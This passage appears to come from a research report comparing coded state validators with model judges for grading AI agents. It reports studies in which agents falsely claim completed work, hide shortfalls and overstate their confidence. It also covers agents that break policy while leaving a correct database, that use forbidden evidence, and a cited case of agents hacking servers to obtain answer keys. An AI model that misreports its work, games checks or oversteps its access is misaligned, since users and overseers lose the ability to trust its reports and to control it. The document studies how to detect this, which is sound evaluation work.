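In a further experiment with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues required the agents to hand parts of the work to subagents. The agents then covered all the files more often, but when they fell short, they failed to disclose it in 83 to 100 percent of runs, depending on the model.

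These rates come from five large jobs that Smyth and colleagues designed to bring out the behavior, partly because simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce it. They warn against generalizing the rates to all agent tasks.

The figure is lower in real work. For *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 reports from SWE-chat, a collection of developers' conversations with coding agents. They compared each report with the earlier conversation and tool records, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.24 percent). This is not the rate at which agents falsely report success, because a report typically contains several claims and one wrong detail is enough to count it.

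The researchers also studied 339 claims that agents withdrew after users challenged them. In 69.3 percent of these, the agent had overstated what it had accomplished. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done," but it had uploaded the work to a different branch from the one the user was waiting for. A validator that read the intended branch would have caught this.

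A state validator would miss some other errors because the work was fine and only the report was wrong. An agent that had created four new to-do files reported that the number of pending items had gone from 6 to 14, when the folder held 10. The files were all there, but the wrong count could mislead the next person or agent to pick up the project if they read the report and not the folder.

Yang, He and colleagues also tested whether a model can find such claims, and their results are much better than Advani's. They gave GPT-6 Astra the report and the preceding record and asked for any unfaithful claims. It found 60 percent of them, and 79 percent of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. With instructions based on the researchers' list of common errors, those figures rose to 87 and 91 percent. Advani's judges were older models, and they had to decide whether a whole run matched a hidden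 reference, while GPT-6 Astra checked individual statements against a record it could search.

Complaints from users are a weaker source. Smyth and colleagues cite *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58 percent of the episodes where agent and developer were at odds. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues collected 6,623 descriptions of agent failures from Reddit, and 10.3 percent concerned actions that the agent had reported but not taken. Both figures are shares of the problems that users noticed. They give little indication of how often agents misreport, because users don't complain about false reports they believe.

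### Scoring the report separately

A report can be wrong in several ways, so one rate isn't enough to describe it. With V for the validator's verdict and R for the report, three conditional probabilities cover the main questions:

- P(V = 1 | R = success), how often a claim of success is true;
- P(R = failure | V = 0), how often the agent admits a failure;
- P(R = success | V = 1), how often it recognizes a success.

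*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the counts needed for all three. Its agents write code to control a simulated two-armed robot in 25 tasks, such as stacking objects or passing them from hand to hand. An agent ends its attempt with a yes-or-no claim of success, and a hidden program checks the physical result without giving the agent feedback. The table covers GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in the study, and Claude Opus 5 in two versions of the surrounding software. Each made 75 attempts.

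| Agent | Successes | True claims of success | Admitted failures | Recognized successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | 55 | 54 of 57 (95%) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 54 of 55 (98%) |
| Claude Opus 5, reference software | 37 | 36 of 49 (73%) | 14 of 38 (37%) | 36 of 37 (97%) |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 34 | 30 of 41 (73%) | 12 of 41 (29%) | 30 of 34 (88%) |

An agent that always claimed success would be right in 73 percent of attempts if it succeeded as often as GPT-6 Astra, but in only 49 percent if it succeeded as often as Claude Opus 5 in the reference software. Both agents' actual claims are right much more often than that. The low rates of admitted failure also cover attempts that ran out of time or tool calls before the agent could make any claim. With Claude Code, 18 of the 41 failures ended this way, compared with 11 that ended in a false claim of success. Lyu and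 colleagues rightly count these attempts separately, since nobody knows what the agent would have reported.

When these agents did report failure, they were right 40 times out of 42. The AppWorld agents showed the same pattern, as did the coding agents in *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build and improve other agents. The AgentSWE records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion, but none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. A team that can't check every run can therefore act on admissions of failure without checking them first and focus its checks on claims of success.

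An agent's stated confidence can help decide which claims to check first. In *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), eight recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, assessed their own progress throughout 100 household tasks. The simulator sometimes made an action go wrong without announcing it, for example by making the agent drop what it was holding. Late in a run, all eight models overestimated their progress by 10.6 to 22.0 percentage points. One model told to eat bread ate an eggplant instead and reported progress with 96 percent confidence.

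The models' confidence was too high on average but still informative. For assessments made after the run, AUROC, here the chance that a randomly chosen correct assessment came with higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, ranged from 0.69 to 0.86 across the models. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found greater overconfidence, with some agents predicting success 77 percent of the time and succeeding 22 percent of the time. In their study, estimates made before the task tended to separate successes from failures better than estimates made afterwards, but in the household results five of the eight models did better afterwards. Kaddour and colleagues got the best-calibrated estimates by asking the agent to look for bugs in the work instead of asking whether it had succeeded.

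A false report doesn't show whether the agent was dishonest or mistaken. The eggplant looks like a mistake, because the model had to interpret pictures and a list of visible objects. The false claims of a complete file review are harder to excuse, since the agent's own tool calls showed which files it had never opened, though it may have lost track. A researcher could distinguish dishonesty from error by showing the agent the relevant readings just before it reports. If it reads "player: 0 cobblestones" and still reports a delivery, a lack of information doesn't explain the false report.

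When a validator decides whether the task was done, the agent's report can be used to measure how well the agent knows what it did and, where it had the evidence in front of it, how honest it is. The report must then not count toward the task score. Yang, He and colleagues propose testing this by grading three reports of the same run, one overstated, one accurate and one needlessly vague. All three should get the same task score but different report scores. They include the vague report because agents learn to say as little as possible when a grader only penalizes false claims. One of their coding agents reported adding a tooltip in seven places when one was still missing. An accurate correction would keep the six finished places and name the missing one. Withdrawing the whole claim would also remove the error, but it would make the report much less useful.

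In Minecraft, an agent could end each run by reporting a status and the amounts it believes it delivered. Suppose it throws ten cobblestones toward the player, who picks up none. The agent has failed the delivery task whatever it reports, and if it reports "Delivered 10", it fails on reporting too. It would get full marks for reporting if it wrote "I threw ten cobblestones near you but couldn't confirm that you picked them up", and the player would know where to look.

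## Is a validator more accurate than a model acting as judge?

When researchers compare graders with human judgments, code that reads the state usually agrees with the humans more often than a model that reads a transcript or looks at screenshots does. But the code usually has better evidence, so higher agreement alone doesn't show that it is better at judging. The table sorts graders from earlier sections by what they read and what decides the grade.

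| What the grader reads | Code decides | A model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Closing message | Advani's word-counting program | A judge that sees only the request and the reply |
| Transcript | SABENCH's list of authorized writes | Advani's five judges |
| Screenshots or video | A program that looks for an expected image | MCU's GPT-4o |
| State | τ-bench, OSWorld, MineExplorer | Odyssey's critic, probably MineNPC-Task's evaluator |

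Comparing two graders in the same row tests code against a model, and comparing two in the same column tests one kind of evidence against another. Many published tests change both at once by comparing a model given screenshots with code given the state.

Graders also differ in whether they are given the answer. The author of a coded validator writes the expected result into it, such as four more cobblestones in the player's inventory. A judge model often gets only the request and has to work out the right result itself, so it can make the same mistake as the agent.

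### Desktop tasks with a shared checklist

In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) built 1,000 tasks for 33 desktop programs, including browsers, spreadsheets and the 3D program Blender. For each program, a model wrote small commands that read the program's state from databases, saved files or its own interface. Each task has about seven checks.

The researchers then had human annotators, a model judge and the code grade 120 finished runs. The judge and the code used the same checklist. The judge read the agent's reasoning and actions, picked the steps most likely to matter for each item, and scored the item from screenshots of those steps. It could also request more screenshots. The code read the program's final state.

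The code agreed with people on 113 of the 120 tasks, and the judge agreed with them on 95. On single checklist items, the code agreed 97.3 percent of the time and the judge 92.2 percent. A task passes only if every item does, so a gap of five points per item became a gap of 15 points per task.

Many of the judge's errors involved details that are hard to see. In one spreadsheet, the agent typed "alpha beta" into a single cell when the task called for one word in each of two neighboring cells. The screenshot looked almost right, but the validator's code could read each cell's exact contents. In command-line tasks, the decisive error message had often scrolled out of view.

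Wei and colleagues had also used a model judge to help debug the code. They ran an agent on 450 simple tasks, had a model grade each run, and compared its grades with the code's. The two disagreed on 159 tasks, and the researchers attributed 76 of those to faults in the code. An automatic repair procedure, which could change the code but not the task or the run, fixed 68 of the 76.

One of the faults involved the photo program darktable. The agent had tagged three pictures as requested, but the validator's code looked for the tags in the wrong database file and failed four of the ten items. The judge had seen the tags on the screen and passed all ten.

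Before the repairs, the code agreed with people on 85.2 percent of the 120 runs, only six points more than the judge. After the repairs, it agreed on 94.1 percent. More than half of its final lead therefore came from debugging, and a model judge had helped find the bugs.

The comparison also leaves out tasks that code is poorly suited to grade. Wei and colleagues set aside 17 tasks that needed visual judgment, such as deciding whether an arrow in a diagram connects the right two boxes.

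### Code that nobody has debugged

Without such debugging, code that reads the state has only a small advantage over a model judge. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested the model Gemini 3 Flash both as a judge that looked at observations from the run and as a programmer that wrote a script for each task. The script read the machine's state once and returned a verdict. The table gives each grader's accuracy and its rate of false passes, the share of failed runs that it passed.

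| Benchmark | Judge's accuracy | Script's accuracy | Judge's false passes | Script's false passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone apps) | 78.4% | 82.4% | 15.4% | 16.9% |
| OSWorld (desktop) | 73.4% | 75.9% | 27.9% | 25.9% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 71.6% | 76.9% | 24.8% | 21.7% |

The scripts were 2.5 to 5.3 points more accurate than the model judges and let through about as many failures. A script gains little from access to the state if it queries the wrong file or tests for something the task didn't require. The reference verdicts came from each benchmark's own validator, not from people, so when that validator is wrong about a run, a grader that got it right is marked wrong.

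Sun and colleagues got better results from a model that explores the machine after the agent stops. It first locates where the program keeps its data, then lists the requirements and chooses a check for each one, such as reading a file or looking at the screen. The agent's claim to have finished can prompt a check but can't satisfy a requirement. If there isn't enough evidence, the model gives no verdict. It gave verdicts on 82 percent of AndroidWorld runs and 78 percent of OSWorld runs, and 95.1 percent and 88.7 percent of those verdicts, respectively, were correct.

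### Successes that the code rejects

On web tasks, coded checks wrongly fail runs more often than they wrongly pass them. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had experts label 1,302 runs by web agents, then compared those labels with the results of the benchmarks' own coded checks and of several model judges. They measured *precision*, the share of a grader's passes that the experts also passed, and *recall*, the share of the experts' passes that the grader also passed.

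The coded checks had a precision of 83.8 percent, so about one pass in six was false. Their recall was 55.9 percent, which means they rejected 44 percent of the runs that experts had accepted. No model judge in the study had a precision above 70 percent, so the judges' passes were less trustworthy than the code's.

A newer judge called WebJudge did better on the same runs. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) reports WebJudge's results using OpenAI's o4-mini.

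| Benchmark | Code: precision | Code: recall | WebJudge: precision | WebJudge: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorkArena | 100% | 91.9% | 100% | 54.1% |
| VisualWebArena | 85.2% | 58.2% | 74.5% | 51.9% |
| WebArena | 79.0% | 53.8% | 81.2% | 58.0% |
| WorkArena++ | 83.3% | 38.5% | 90.0% | 17.3% |
| AssistantBench | 25.0% | 12.5% | 100% | 25.0% |

The overall recall of 55.9 percent is a poor estimate for state validators, because many of the checks it covers read something other than state. AssistantBench, for example, compares the agent's answer to a question with a stored answer. One agent in the study replied with a sentence that correctly named Acadia National Park, and the code failed it because the sentence didn't match the stored answer exactly. That kind of check belongs in the first row of the grid of graders, with the programs that read only the closing message.

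WorkArena comes closer to a test of state validators. Its tasks take place on the business platform ServiceNow, and many of its checks query the platform's records. Its checking code did very well on these tasks. But in WorkArena++, which combines such tasks into longer workflows, the code rejected more than 60 percent of the runs that experts accepted. Some of the longer checks may be too strict. The experts worked from recordings, so they may also have accepted runs with a wrong value in the database. They agreed with each other 89.3 percent of the time.

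Lù and colleagues also asked the judges about side effects. When a judge reported one, the experts agreed only about 7 percent of the time. If the judge had been given a delta, it would only have had to decide whether the user wanted each change.

Judges have improved since then. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge for web tasks that writes its criteria before it sees the run, then scores every screenshot for relevance to each criterion and examines the most relevant ones. A separate pass looks for side effects, such as an unrequested item in the shopping cart. The judge agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. Its false-pass rate was between 1 and 8 percent, compared with at least 22 percent for WebJudge and at least 45 percent for an older judge called WebVoyager. The new judge runs on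 a newer model than either, though Rosset and colleagues attribute the improvement to its design.

The remaining errors often come from the evidence. *WindowsWorld* (2026) compares a vision model with two human annotators on 100 desktop tasks. The model's final verdicts agreed with the annotators' at a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model passed some runs because another window covered the part of the screen that showed the failure. It failed others because the agent minimized the window after reaching the goal.

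### What judges miss in a transcript

A judge can appear to detect faults that it had no way of seeing. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) demonstrated this with a simulated customer-support desk, where a scripted agent follows a written refund procedure without error. A program changed one step of a correct run and replayed it, for example by making the agent skip the eligibility check or refund the wrong amount. This produced 300 faulty runs, 50 for each of six kinds of fault, alongside 100 clean ones. Nobody had to label the runs, because the faulty step was always the one the program had changed.

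In four of the six kinds, the agent's closing reply was identical to the reply in the clean run. Mohammadi gave a small 2024 model, Qwen2.5-14B, only the customer's request and that reply. It flagged between 34 and 76 percent of the faulty runs, depending on the kind. But it had received exactly the same text for the clean runs, and it flagged those just as often, including 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds. Mohammadi therefore uses a measure that subtracts these false alarms:

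Δ = (share of faulty runs flagged) − (share of their clean originals flagged).

For these four kinds, Δ was 0. Δ rose to 1 when the same model saw every step and was told to check each one. It then flagged all 200 faulty runs and none of the 100 clean ones. The instruction contributed to the increase, since Δ was 0.69 when the model saw every step but was asked only about the reply.

The experiment also compared a program with eight rules to a model that read the same steps. Neither raised a false alarm on the clean runs, but the program found 200 of the 300 faults and the model found 257. Most of the difference came from runs that broke none of the eight rules, in which the agent looked up the order twice and never read the refund policy. Mohammadi later wrote a rule that caught all 50 of these runs. But when a real agent worked at the same desk, the new rule also flagged 27 of the 47 runs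 that the original checks had passed.

Neither grader reliably caught invented promises. The rules did not check the wording of the reply. The model caught one false sentence in all eight runs that contained it, but caught the other three sentences in only 1 of 42 runs. One of those it missed was "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order." Nothing in the run had changed a subscription, so a validator could have shown that this was false by reading the customer's account.

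The perfect score on 200 faults doesn't carry over to mistakes agents make on their own. When Qwen2.5-14B worked as the agent, the rules and a check of the outcome flagged 13 of its 60 runs. The same model, acting as the step-by-step judge, flagged only 6 of those 13. In the 7 it missed, the agent had looked up the order, stopped, and written a reply that sounded like a resolution.

A state validator that read only the final refund or escalation would also have missed faults in this test. It would have caught the 125 injected faults that changed the outcome but not the 175 that didn't.

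### A judge that nobody listened to

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) report much worse results from a deployed agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. They generated test conversations, had people review the transcripts, and counted how many of the confirmed problems the automatic quality gate had caught. In one batch the gate caught 2 of 9 recurring problems. In a batch of 100 conversations it caught none of 23 defects. Typical defects were items in the cart that the customer hadn't ordered, and orders the agent failed to place after the customer confirmed them.

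The gate didn't use the model judge's scores, though the title suggests that the judge overlooked four problems out of five. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. The judge separately scored each conversation on intent, brand voice and personalization, and could add a note about a suspected bug. In a set of 220 conversations, the gate passed all of them, but the judge wrote such a note for 125. Of these notes, 114 described a problem with the cart or with confirming the order. The judge had no category for such problems, so it filed 113 of them under brand voice.

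Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge often detects the defects but the system then discards its findings. That is plausible, but many of the findings may be false alarms. When two people independently reviewed a sample of 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, far below the judge's rate of 57 percent. The study is good evidence that this quality gate made poor use of the judge's findings, but it gives no usable figure for the judge's accuracy.

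The judge had no category for half of the 30 recurring problems that people confirmed, which involved things like the state of the cart, safety or recovery from an error. Many of these problems show up only when a grader compares one turn with another. Zhang and colleagues propose giving the judge the cart before and after each turn, which is a delta, but they haven't tested this. Code could do much of the comparison without a judge. For example, it could use subtraction to detect that the cart gained two flat whites when the customer asked for one.

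### Giving the judge the state

If poor evidence were the judge's only weakness, a model with full access to the state should do about as well as code. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) tested such a model as part of a desktop agent. When the agent says it has finished, a fresh model called the *finish gate* receives the task and can read files, databases and web pages but can't edit them. It never sees the agent's messages, plan or reasons for stopping, so a confident report can't sway it. If the gate finds a fault, the agent gets up to three rounds to fix it.

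The researchers compared the gate's final verdicts with the official scores for 105 runs on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long desktop tasks.

| Gate's verdict | Full success | Imperfect result |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 28 | 68 |
| Fail | 1 | 8 |

The gate was usually right when it rejected a run, but it passed almost 90 percent of the imperfect ones. It matched the official result in 36 of the 105 runs, while a gate that passed every run would have matched in 29.

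The gate was best at finding structural faults, such as a missing file or a result in the wrong place. In one case, it caught that the calendar program had stored only 8 of the 14 events in a calendar the agent had downloaded in full. Wrong values were much harder to catch. If the agent misread an instruction or took a figure from the wrong document, the gate tended to read the same material the same way and reach the same wrong answer. According to Yang and colleagues, a structural check could have caught only 14 of the 68 false passes.

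These figures understate how useful the gate was, because they leave out faults the agent fixed after a rejection. Without the gate, the agent's success rate fell from 26.9 to 23.1 percent, a difference of about four tasks.

Unlike a coded validator, the gate has no expected answer built in, though many Minecraft requests supply one. If the request is "collect 20 oak logs", the gate can compare that number with the inventory, but if it is "get enough wood for a cabin", the gate has to estimate the amount, as the agent did. A model also needs a sound criterion, which Odyssey's critic lacked.

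### State inferred from tool calls

Some teams want to grade by state but have no environment to read it from. Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*, point out that AppWorld took 14 months and about 100,000 lines of code to build. They replaced the database with language models in their own tests of shopping and payment agents at PayPal. One model simulates the customer, and others simulate the tools. Another, the *state tracker*, infers the account's current state from the conversation and tool calls and keeps a written record of it. If a tool reports that it added $200, the tracker raises the balance by $200. A judge then compares the final record with the result the test's author expected.

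Three people checked 50 of the tracker's updates and found 92 percent of them correct. This measures how well the record follows from the transcript. Because models simulate the tools, there is no real database to check the record against. On a live system, the same method would miss cases where a tool reported success but saved nothing. In Minecraft, a tracker that relied on the bot's command for giving items would record that the player had ten cobblestones that were still on the ground.

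Chuang and colleagues report that the judge agreed with people over 90 percent of the time, but their appendix gives a lower figure for whether the agent had reached the goal, the question that matters most here. Two experts and the judge all agreed on that question in 82.7 percent of conversations. All three agreed in 94.7 percent of cases on whether the simulated customer had made something up, and equally often on whether the tools had. The three figures average just over 90 percent. Agreement among three graders is a stricter standard than agreement between two, so the judge probably matched each expert on the goal question more than 82.7 percent of the time.

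Using the tracker instead of reading the state directly adds a chance of error at every update and removes the main protection against tools that misreport. But it lets a team test an agent before the real tools exist.

### Where a judge is the better choice

Judges are better suited to matters of taste, such as the style of a house, which MCU and BASALT left to a model or to people. A judge can also accept a valid solution that the author of the criterion didn't foresee, as with the sentence about Acadia National Park. But this flexibility also causes errors. Rosset and colleagues found that models often add requirements that aren't in the task and then penalize agents for not meeting them.

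A judge may also be the only option when the grader can't read the state. A team that tests an agent on public shopping sites can't access the shops' databases, but it has the screenshots. The same is true when a bot delivers cobblestones on someone else's Minecraft server. A model could still judge the delivery from the fact that the stones disappeared near the player, who then wrote "thanks." That is weaker evidence than an inventory reading, so the verdict deserves less confidence.

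### Cost, repeatability and effort

A coded validator takes almost no time to run, while Mohammadi's step-by-step judge took 10.4 seconds per run on a workstation. At that speed, grading the 182,520 runs in the ThinkingBox study would take 22 days on one machine. Taking a majority vote among three answers from the judge tripled the time and brought no measurable gain, because the judge tended to repeat the same mistakes.

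Repeating a test can also change a judge's verdicts. When Mohammadi repeated the tests with a newer version of the software that runs the model, the judge that saw only the reply changed its decision on 111 of 400 runs, while the judge that saw every step changed only 8. Much of the instability therefore came from asking a model to decide without enough evidence.

Changing the judge model can shift every score. When Chuang and colleagues replaced a GPT judge with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the measured success rates of five agents fell by 5 to 12 points. The agents stayed in the same order, but a reader couldn't rely on the success rates. Judges also differ on individual runs. Two models that reviewed 150 failed runs for *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) disagreed on the verdict or the type of fault in 74 of them.

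Validators and judges need their criteria written at different times. A coded validator needs new conditions for every task and new ways to read the state for every program. Wei and colleagues' system has almost 18 commands per program, and although a model wrote them, the code still needed repairs. A general judge takes more work at the start. An expert spent three weeks and ran 32 experiments to develop Rosset and colleagues' judge, and about half of the improvement came from better criteria. An automated research agent reached about 70 percent of the expert's result in a day. Once developed, the judge can grade a new web task without anyone writing code for it.

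A team that can run both a validator and a judge can use the validator's result as the grade and have a person review the runs where the judge disagrees. In Wei and colleagues' debugging runs, the validator code was at fault in nearly half of the tasks where the two disagreed. In Minecraft, the code might fail a ten-block wall because two of its blocks are mossy cobblestone, while a judge that looks at a picture passes it. The reviewer can then consider whether the player would mind the moss and, if not, add mossy cobblestone to the list of acceptable blocks.

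## What can two snapshots not show?

One request in the MineNPC-Task study was to mine five cobblestone blocks with a golden pickaxe. Suppose one agent does this, and another carries a golden pickaxe but digs with an iron one. Both finish in the same place with five more cobblestones. If the snapshot records only positions and item counts, the two runs look identical, so the validator must give them the same verdict.

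This follows from the definition of V, the validator's verdict, which depends only on the snapshots and the task. For any two runs A and B of the same task:

if s0(A) = s0(B) and sT(A) = sT(B), then V(A) = V(B).

When A did what the player asked and B didn't, the verdict is wrong for one of them. Neither a cleverer criterion nor a model that reads the same two snapshots can fix this. The model's answer might vary between readings, but the variation would have nothing to do with the pickaxe.

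The argument also gives a minimum number of errors. Suppose 100 runs produce the same pair of snapshots, and the agent used the golden pickaxe in 70 of them. A validator that passes them all makes 30 errors, and one that fails them all makes 70, so no validator can make fewer than 30. For a larger set of runs, group together those with the same snapshots and add up the smaller number in each group:

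minimum errors = sum over groups of min(runs that completed the task, runs that didn't).

Only more evidence can lower this minimum. In the pickaxe case, adding each tool's wear to the snapshot is enough, because tools wear down as they break blocks. The golden pickaxe then has five uses' worth of added wear in one run and none in the other.

### Events between the snapshots

Sometimes the game's rules fix the order of events. Stairs need planks and planks need logs, so an agent that turned logs into stairs must have made the planks first. In other cases the order leaves no trace. Mohan Doss and colleagues require their agent to get explicit confirmation before it does anything destructive. Suppose a player wants an old shed gone. An agent that waits for the player's "yes" before tearing it down leaves the same empty plot as one that tears it down first and asks afterwards.

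Two snapshots also can't show damage that the agent fully repairs before the second one. The agent might break two logs out of the cabin wall to take a shortcut, then put them back. The wall is whole in both snapshots, but monsters could have walked in during the minute it was open. Many players wouldn't mind that, but they might mind if the agent borrowed their only diamond pickaxe and returned it after they had spent ten minutes looking for it. Some repairs only seem complete. If the agent kills a cow and breeds a replacement, the number of cows is right but one identifier is new.

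The difference between two snapshots also doesn't show who did the work. If the player places the last six blocks of a wall the agent was asked to build, the agent still passes. In a team of agents, one can do all the work while another stands idle, and the finished building looks the same as if they had shared it.

### State outside the snapshot

The evidence may be in a part of the world that the snapshot doesn't cover. An agent told to clear the junk out of its inventory could dump it in a neighbor's chest 200 blocks away. A larger snapshot would show that, but some of what players ask for isn't in the game world. In one of Mohan Doss and colleagues' scenarios, the player types "remember this as weapon_storage." The agent saves the name and coordinates in its own memory, and nothing in Minecraft changes. A validator would have to read that memory, or wait until the player asks for something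 from the weapon storage and check where the agent goes.

Judgments of taste raise a different problem. An ugly house and a handsome one contain different blocks, so their snapshots differ and the equivalence argument doesn't apply. But the validator has no rule for deciding from a list of blocks whether a house looks good, and recording more of the world won't supply one.

### What could verify the 216 subtasks?

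Mohan Doss and colleagues sort their 216 subtasks by activity, such as resource collection (32 percent) and navigation (28 percent). The table below sorts them by the evidence a validator would need, a grouping made for this report.

The rule is to read each subtask literally and ask what must be true of the world once it is complete. A stated purpose doesn't count, so "Locate a nearby tree to collect wood" requires only locating the tree. A subtask with two parts is classified by the part that completes it, so "Return to the player and give the bread" is a transfer.

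| Evidence needed | Subtasks | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's inventory, including what is in its hand | 66 | 31% | "Harvest 5 wheat" |
| The agent's position | 47 | 22% | "Go to the mine" |
| Blocks, including the contents of a furnace | 16 | 7% | "Build 4 by 2 blocks" |
| Items given to a player or dropped | 22 | 10% | "Deliver the 3 bread to the player" |
| Nothing in the final state | 65 | 30% | "Locate the nearest chest" |

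In the last group, 55 subtasks require the agent to find, check or identify something, such as "Check inventory for diamond pickaxe." Six require it to open a chest, three to choose a building site, and one to punch the player. An agent that has located the nearest chest can be in the same place, with the same items, as one that hasn't.

Other readers could group some subtasks differently. Five subtasks such as "Select diamond pickaxe from inventory" count under inventory here, on the assumption that the agent should end up holding the item. Two that begin with "Ensure" count as conditions on the state. Moving all seven to the last group would raise its share to 33 percent. If standing close to something counted as locating it, about 30 subtasks would move to the position group, and the last group's share would fall to roughly 15 percent. MineExplorer's template for finding things counts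 a target as found when the agent is close to it and facing it.

Just over half of the subtasks (113) concern inventory or position, and Mohan Doss and colleagues' snapshot records both. But a correct item count doesn't always show that the agent completed an inventory subtask. Of the 66 inventory subtasks, three specify the tool the agent must use, and about 20 specify where an item must come from.

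The study's failure rate of 33 percent (71 of 216) is based on a total that includes the 65 subtasks that the state could not verify. If none of the failures fell among them, the agent failed 47 percent of the subtasks that the state could verify (71 of 151). An evaluator can often avoid this problem by not grading steps that the state cannot verify. If the next step is to take a pickaxe from the chest, a pickaxe in the inventory is good evidence that the agent found the chest.

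### Correct databases and broken rules

Customer-service tests give some idea of how often a correct final state conceals misconduct. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, ran three models from 2025 on τ-bench, four times per task. For each run that the benchmark passed, GPT-5 read the company's policy, the task's expected result and the full transcript, and answered six yes-or-no questions:

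- Did the agent's actions follow the policy?
- Did it describe the policy correctly?
- Did its claims about its actions match its tool calls?
- Did the facts it gave match the tool results?
- Did it respect the customer's stated wishes?
- Did it answer the customer's questions?

A single "no" turned the success into what Cao and colleagues call a *corrupt success*.

| Agent | Domain | Success rate | Success with no violation | Corrupt share of successes |
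|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

The violations change the ranking. Mistral beats Kimi in retail on the benchmark's own score, but Kimi has more successes without a violation.

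In one airline run, a customer wanted the refund for a flight change to go to a certificate. The booking system rejected the certificate, so Kimi put the refund on a gift card without asking. The gift card was the benchmark's correct answer, so the final database was correct. The database would have been the same if Kimi had asked and the customer had agreed. Kimi also told the customer that an 11 p.m. flight would leave at 5 p.m., an error that no database comparison could detect.

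The range of 27 to 78 percent is too high as an estimate of hidden misconduct, because most of the six questions concern what the agent said. In the airline domain, the agent's decisions or actions broke policy in only 50 of the 131 corrupt successes, and some of those were improper offers that it never carried out. Counting all 50, the rate is about 11 percent of GPT-5's airline successes, 15 percent of Kimi's and 28 percent of Mistral's.

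Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 cases by hand and upheld 124. They checked only violations the judge had reported, so their review doesn't show how many the judge missed.

A rate like this also depends on how minor a breach can be and still count as a violation. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports at least one procedural violation in 48 of 58 τ²-Bench runs with a perfect score. But a common violation was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which often does no harm even though the rules forbid it. A benchmark can report task success and rule compliance separately. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026), for example, counts both the runs that met the goal and the runs that met it without a violation.

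### Right answers from forbidden evidence

An agent that cheats by reading the world's seed can dig straight to the diamonds and end up with the same diamonds in its inventory as an agent that searched for an hour. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) calls an answer *state-invalid correct* if it is true but the agent reached it through evidence it wasn't allowed to use. For example, suppose an agent is asked whether an employee, Morgan, could have known on March 5 that a customer was likely to leave. If the agent answers "yes" because of a report from March 12, it has used evidence that didn't exist on March 5, even if "yes" is right.

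GroundEval compares the agent's recorded searches and documents with a list of what the person in the question could see at the time. It scores both the answer and the route the agent took to it, combines the two scores in a weighted average, and multiplies the result by (1 − v)², where v is the rate of violations across the agent's tool calls. An agent with a violation rate of 25 percent keeps 56 percent of its score.

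Flynt tested the method on a simulated company's records, which involve 72 people inside and outside the company. One question was whether Patty in human resources could have known about a certain design discussion. The agent opened meeting transcripts that Patty's role couldn't access, and GroundEval recorded seven violations. But the agent also gave the wrong answer, as it did in the other two runs Flynt describes in detail, so a check of the answers alone would have failed all three. GroundEval therefore clearly defines the fault and provides a way to test for it, but offers little evidence of how often agents get the right answer this way.

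*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a real-world security incident at OpenAI in which agents hacked other organizations' servers to obtain a test's answer keys. A validator that only compared answers would have given those agents full marks.

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, measured a milder fault, answering from memory instead of from the files. They asked models where particular functions were in 16 public code repositories. Two large models, Qwen3.5-397B and Gemma-4-31B, answered correctly about half the time, but with the standard instructions none of their correct answers passed a test requiring every name, file path and number in the answer to have appeared in a tool result. The test is strict, since a path the agent pieced together from separate folder names could fail. But a model judge that read the whole record found fewer supported answers across the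 experiment than the test did, 6.4 percent compared with 20.9 percent.

### Counters and event logs

A Minecraft server keeps running totals for each player, not only of blocks broken but also of uses of each kind of tool, chests opened and damage dealt. If both snapshots include these totals, the validator has evidence for seven of the 65 subtasks in the last group, six about opening a chest and one about punching the player. But the chest total wouldn't show which chest the agent opened.

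Totals also don't show how events are connected. Suppose an agent breaks five cobblestone blocks and five dirt blocks, using the golden pickaxe five times and the iron one five times. The totals are the same whether it used the golden pickaxe on the cobblestone, as the player asked, or on the dirt.

An event log can settle the question if each entry records the time, player, block and tool. The validator looks for five entries with cobblestone and the golden pickaxe. For the shed, it compares when the player said "yes" with when the first block broke. For the wall, it counts the blocks the agent itself placed.

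The main drawback of logging events is that someone needs access to the server to install the logging software. The author also has to choose in advance which events to record. Mohan Doss and colleagues' snapshot has no event counters, and they acknowledge that their released logs emphasize the end state. A log of game events also wouldn't settle the 55 subtasks about finding and checking, because noticing a chest isn't an event in the game.

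### Snapshots during the run

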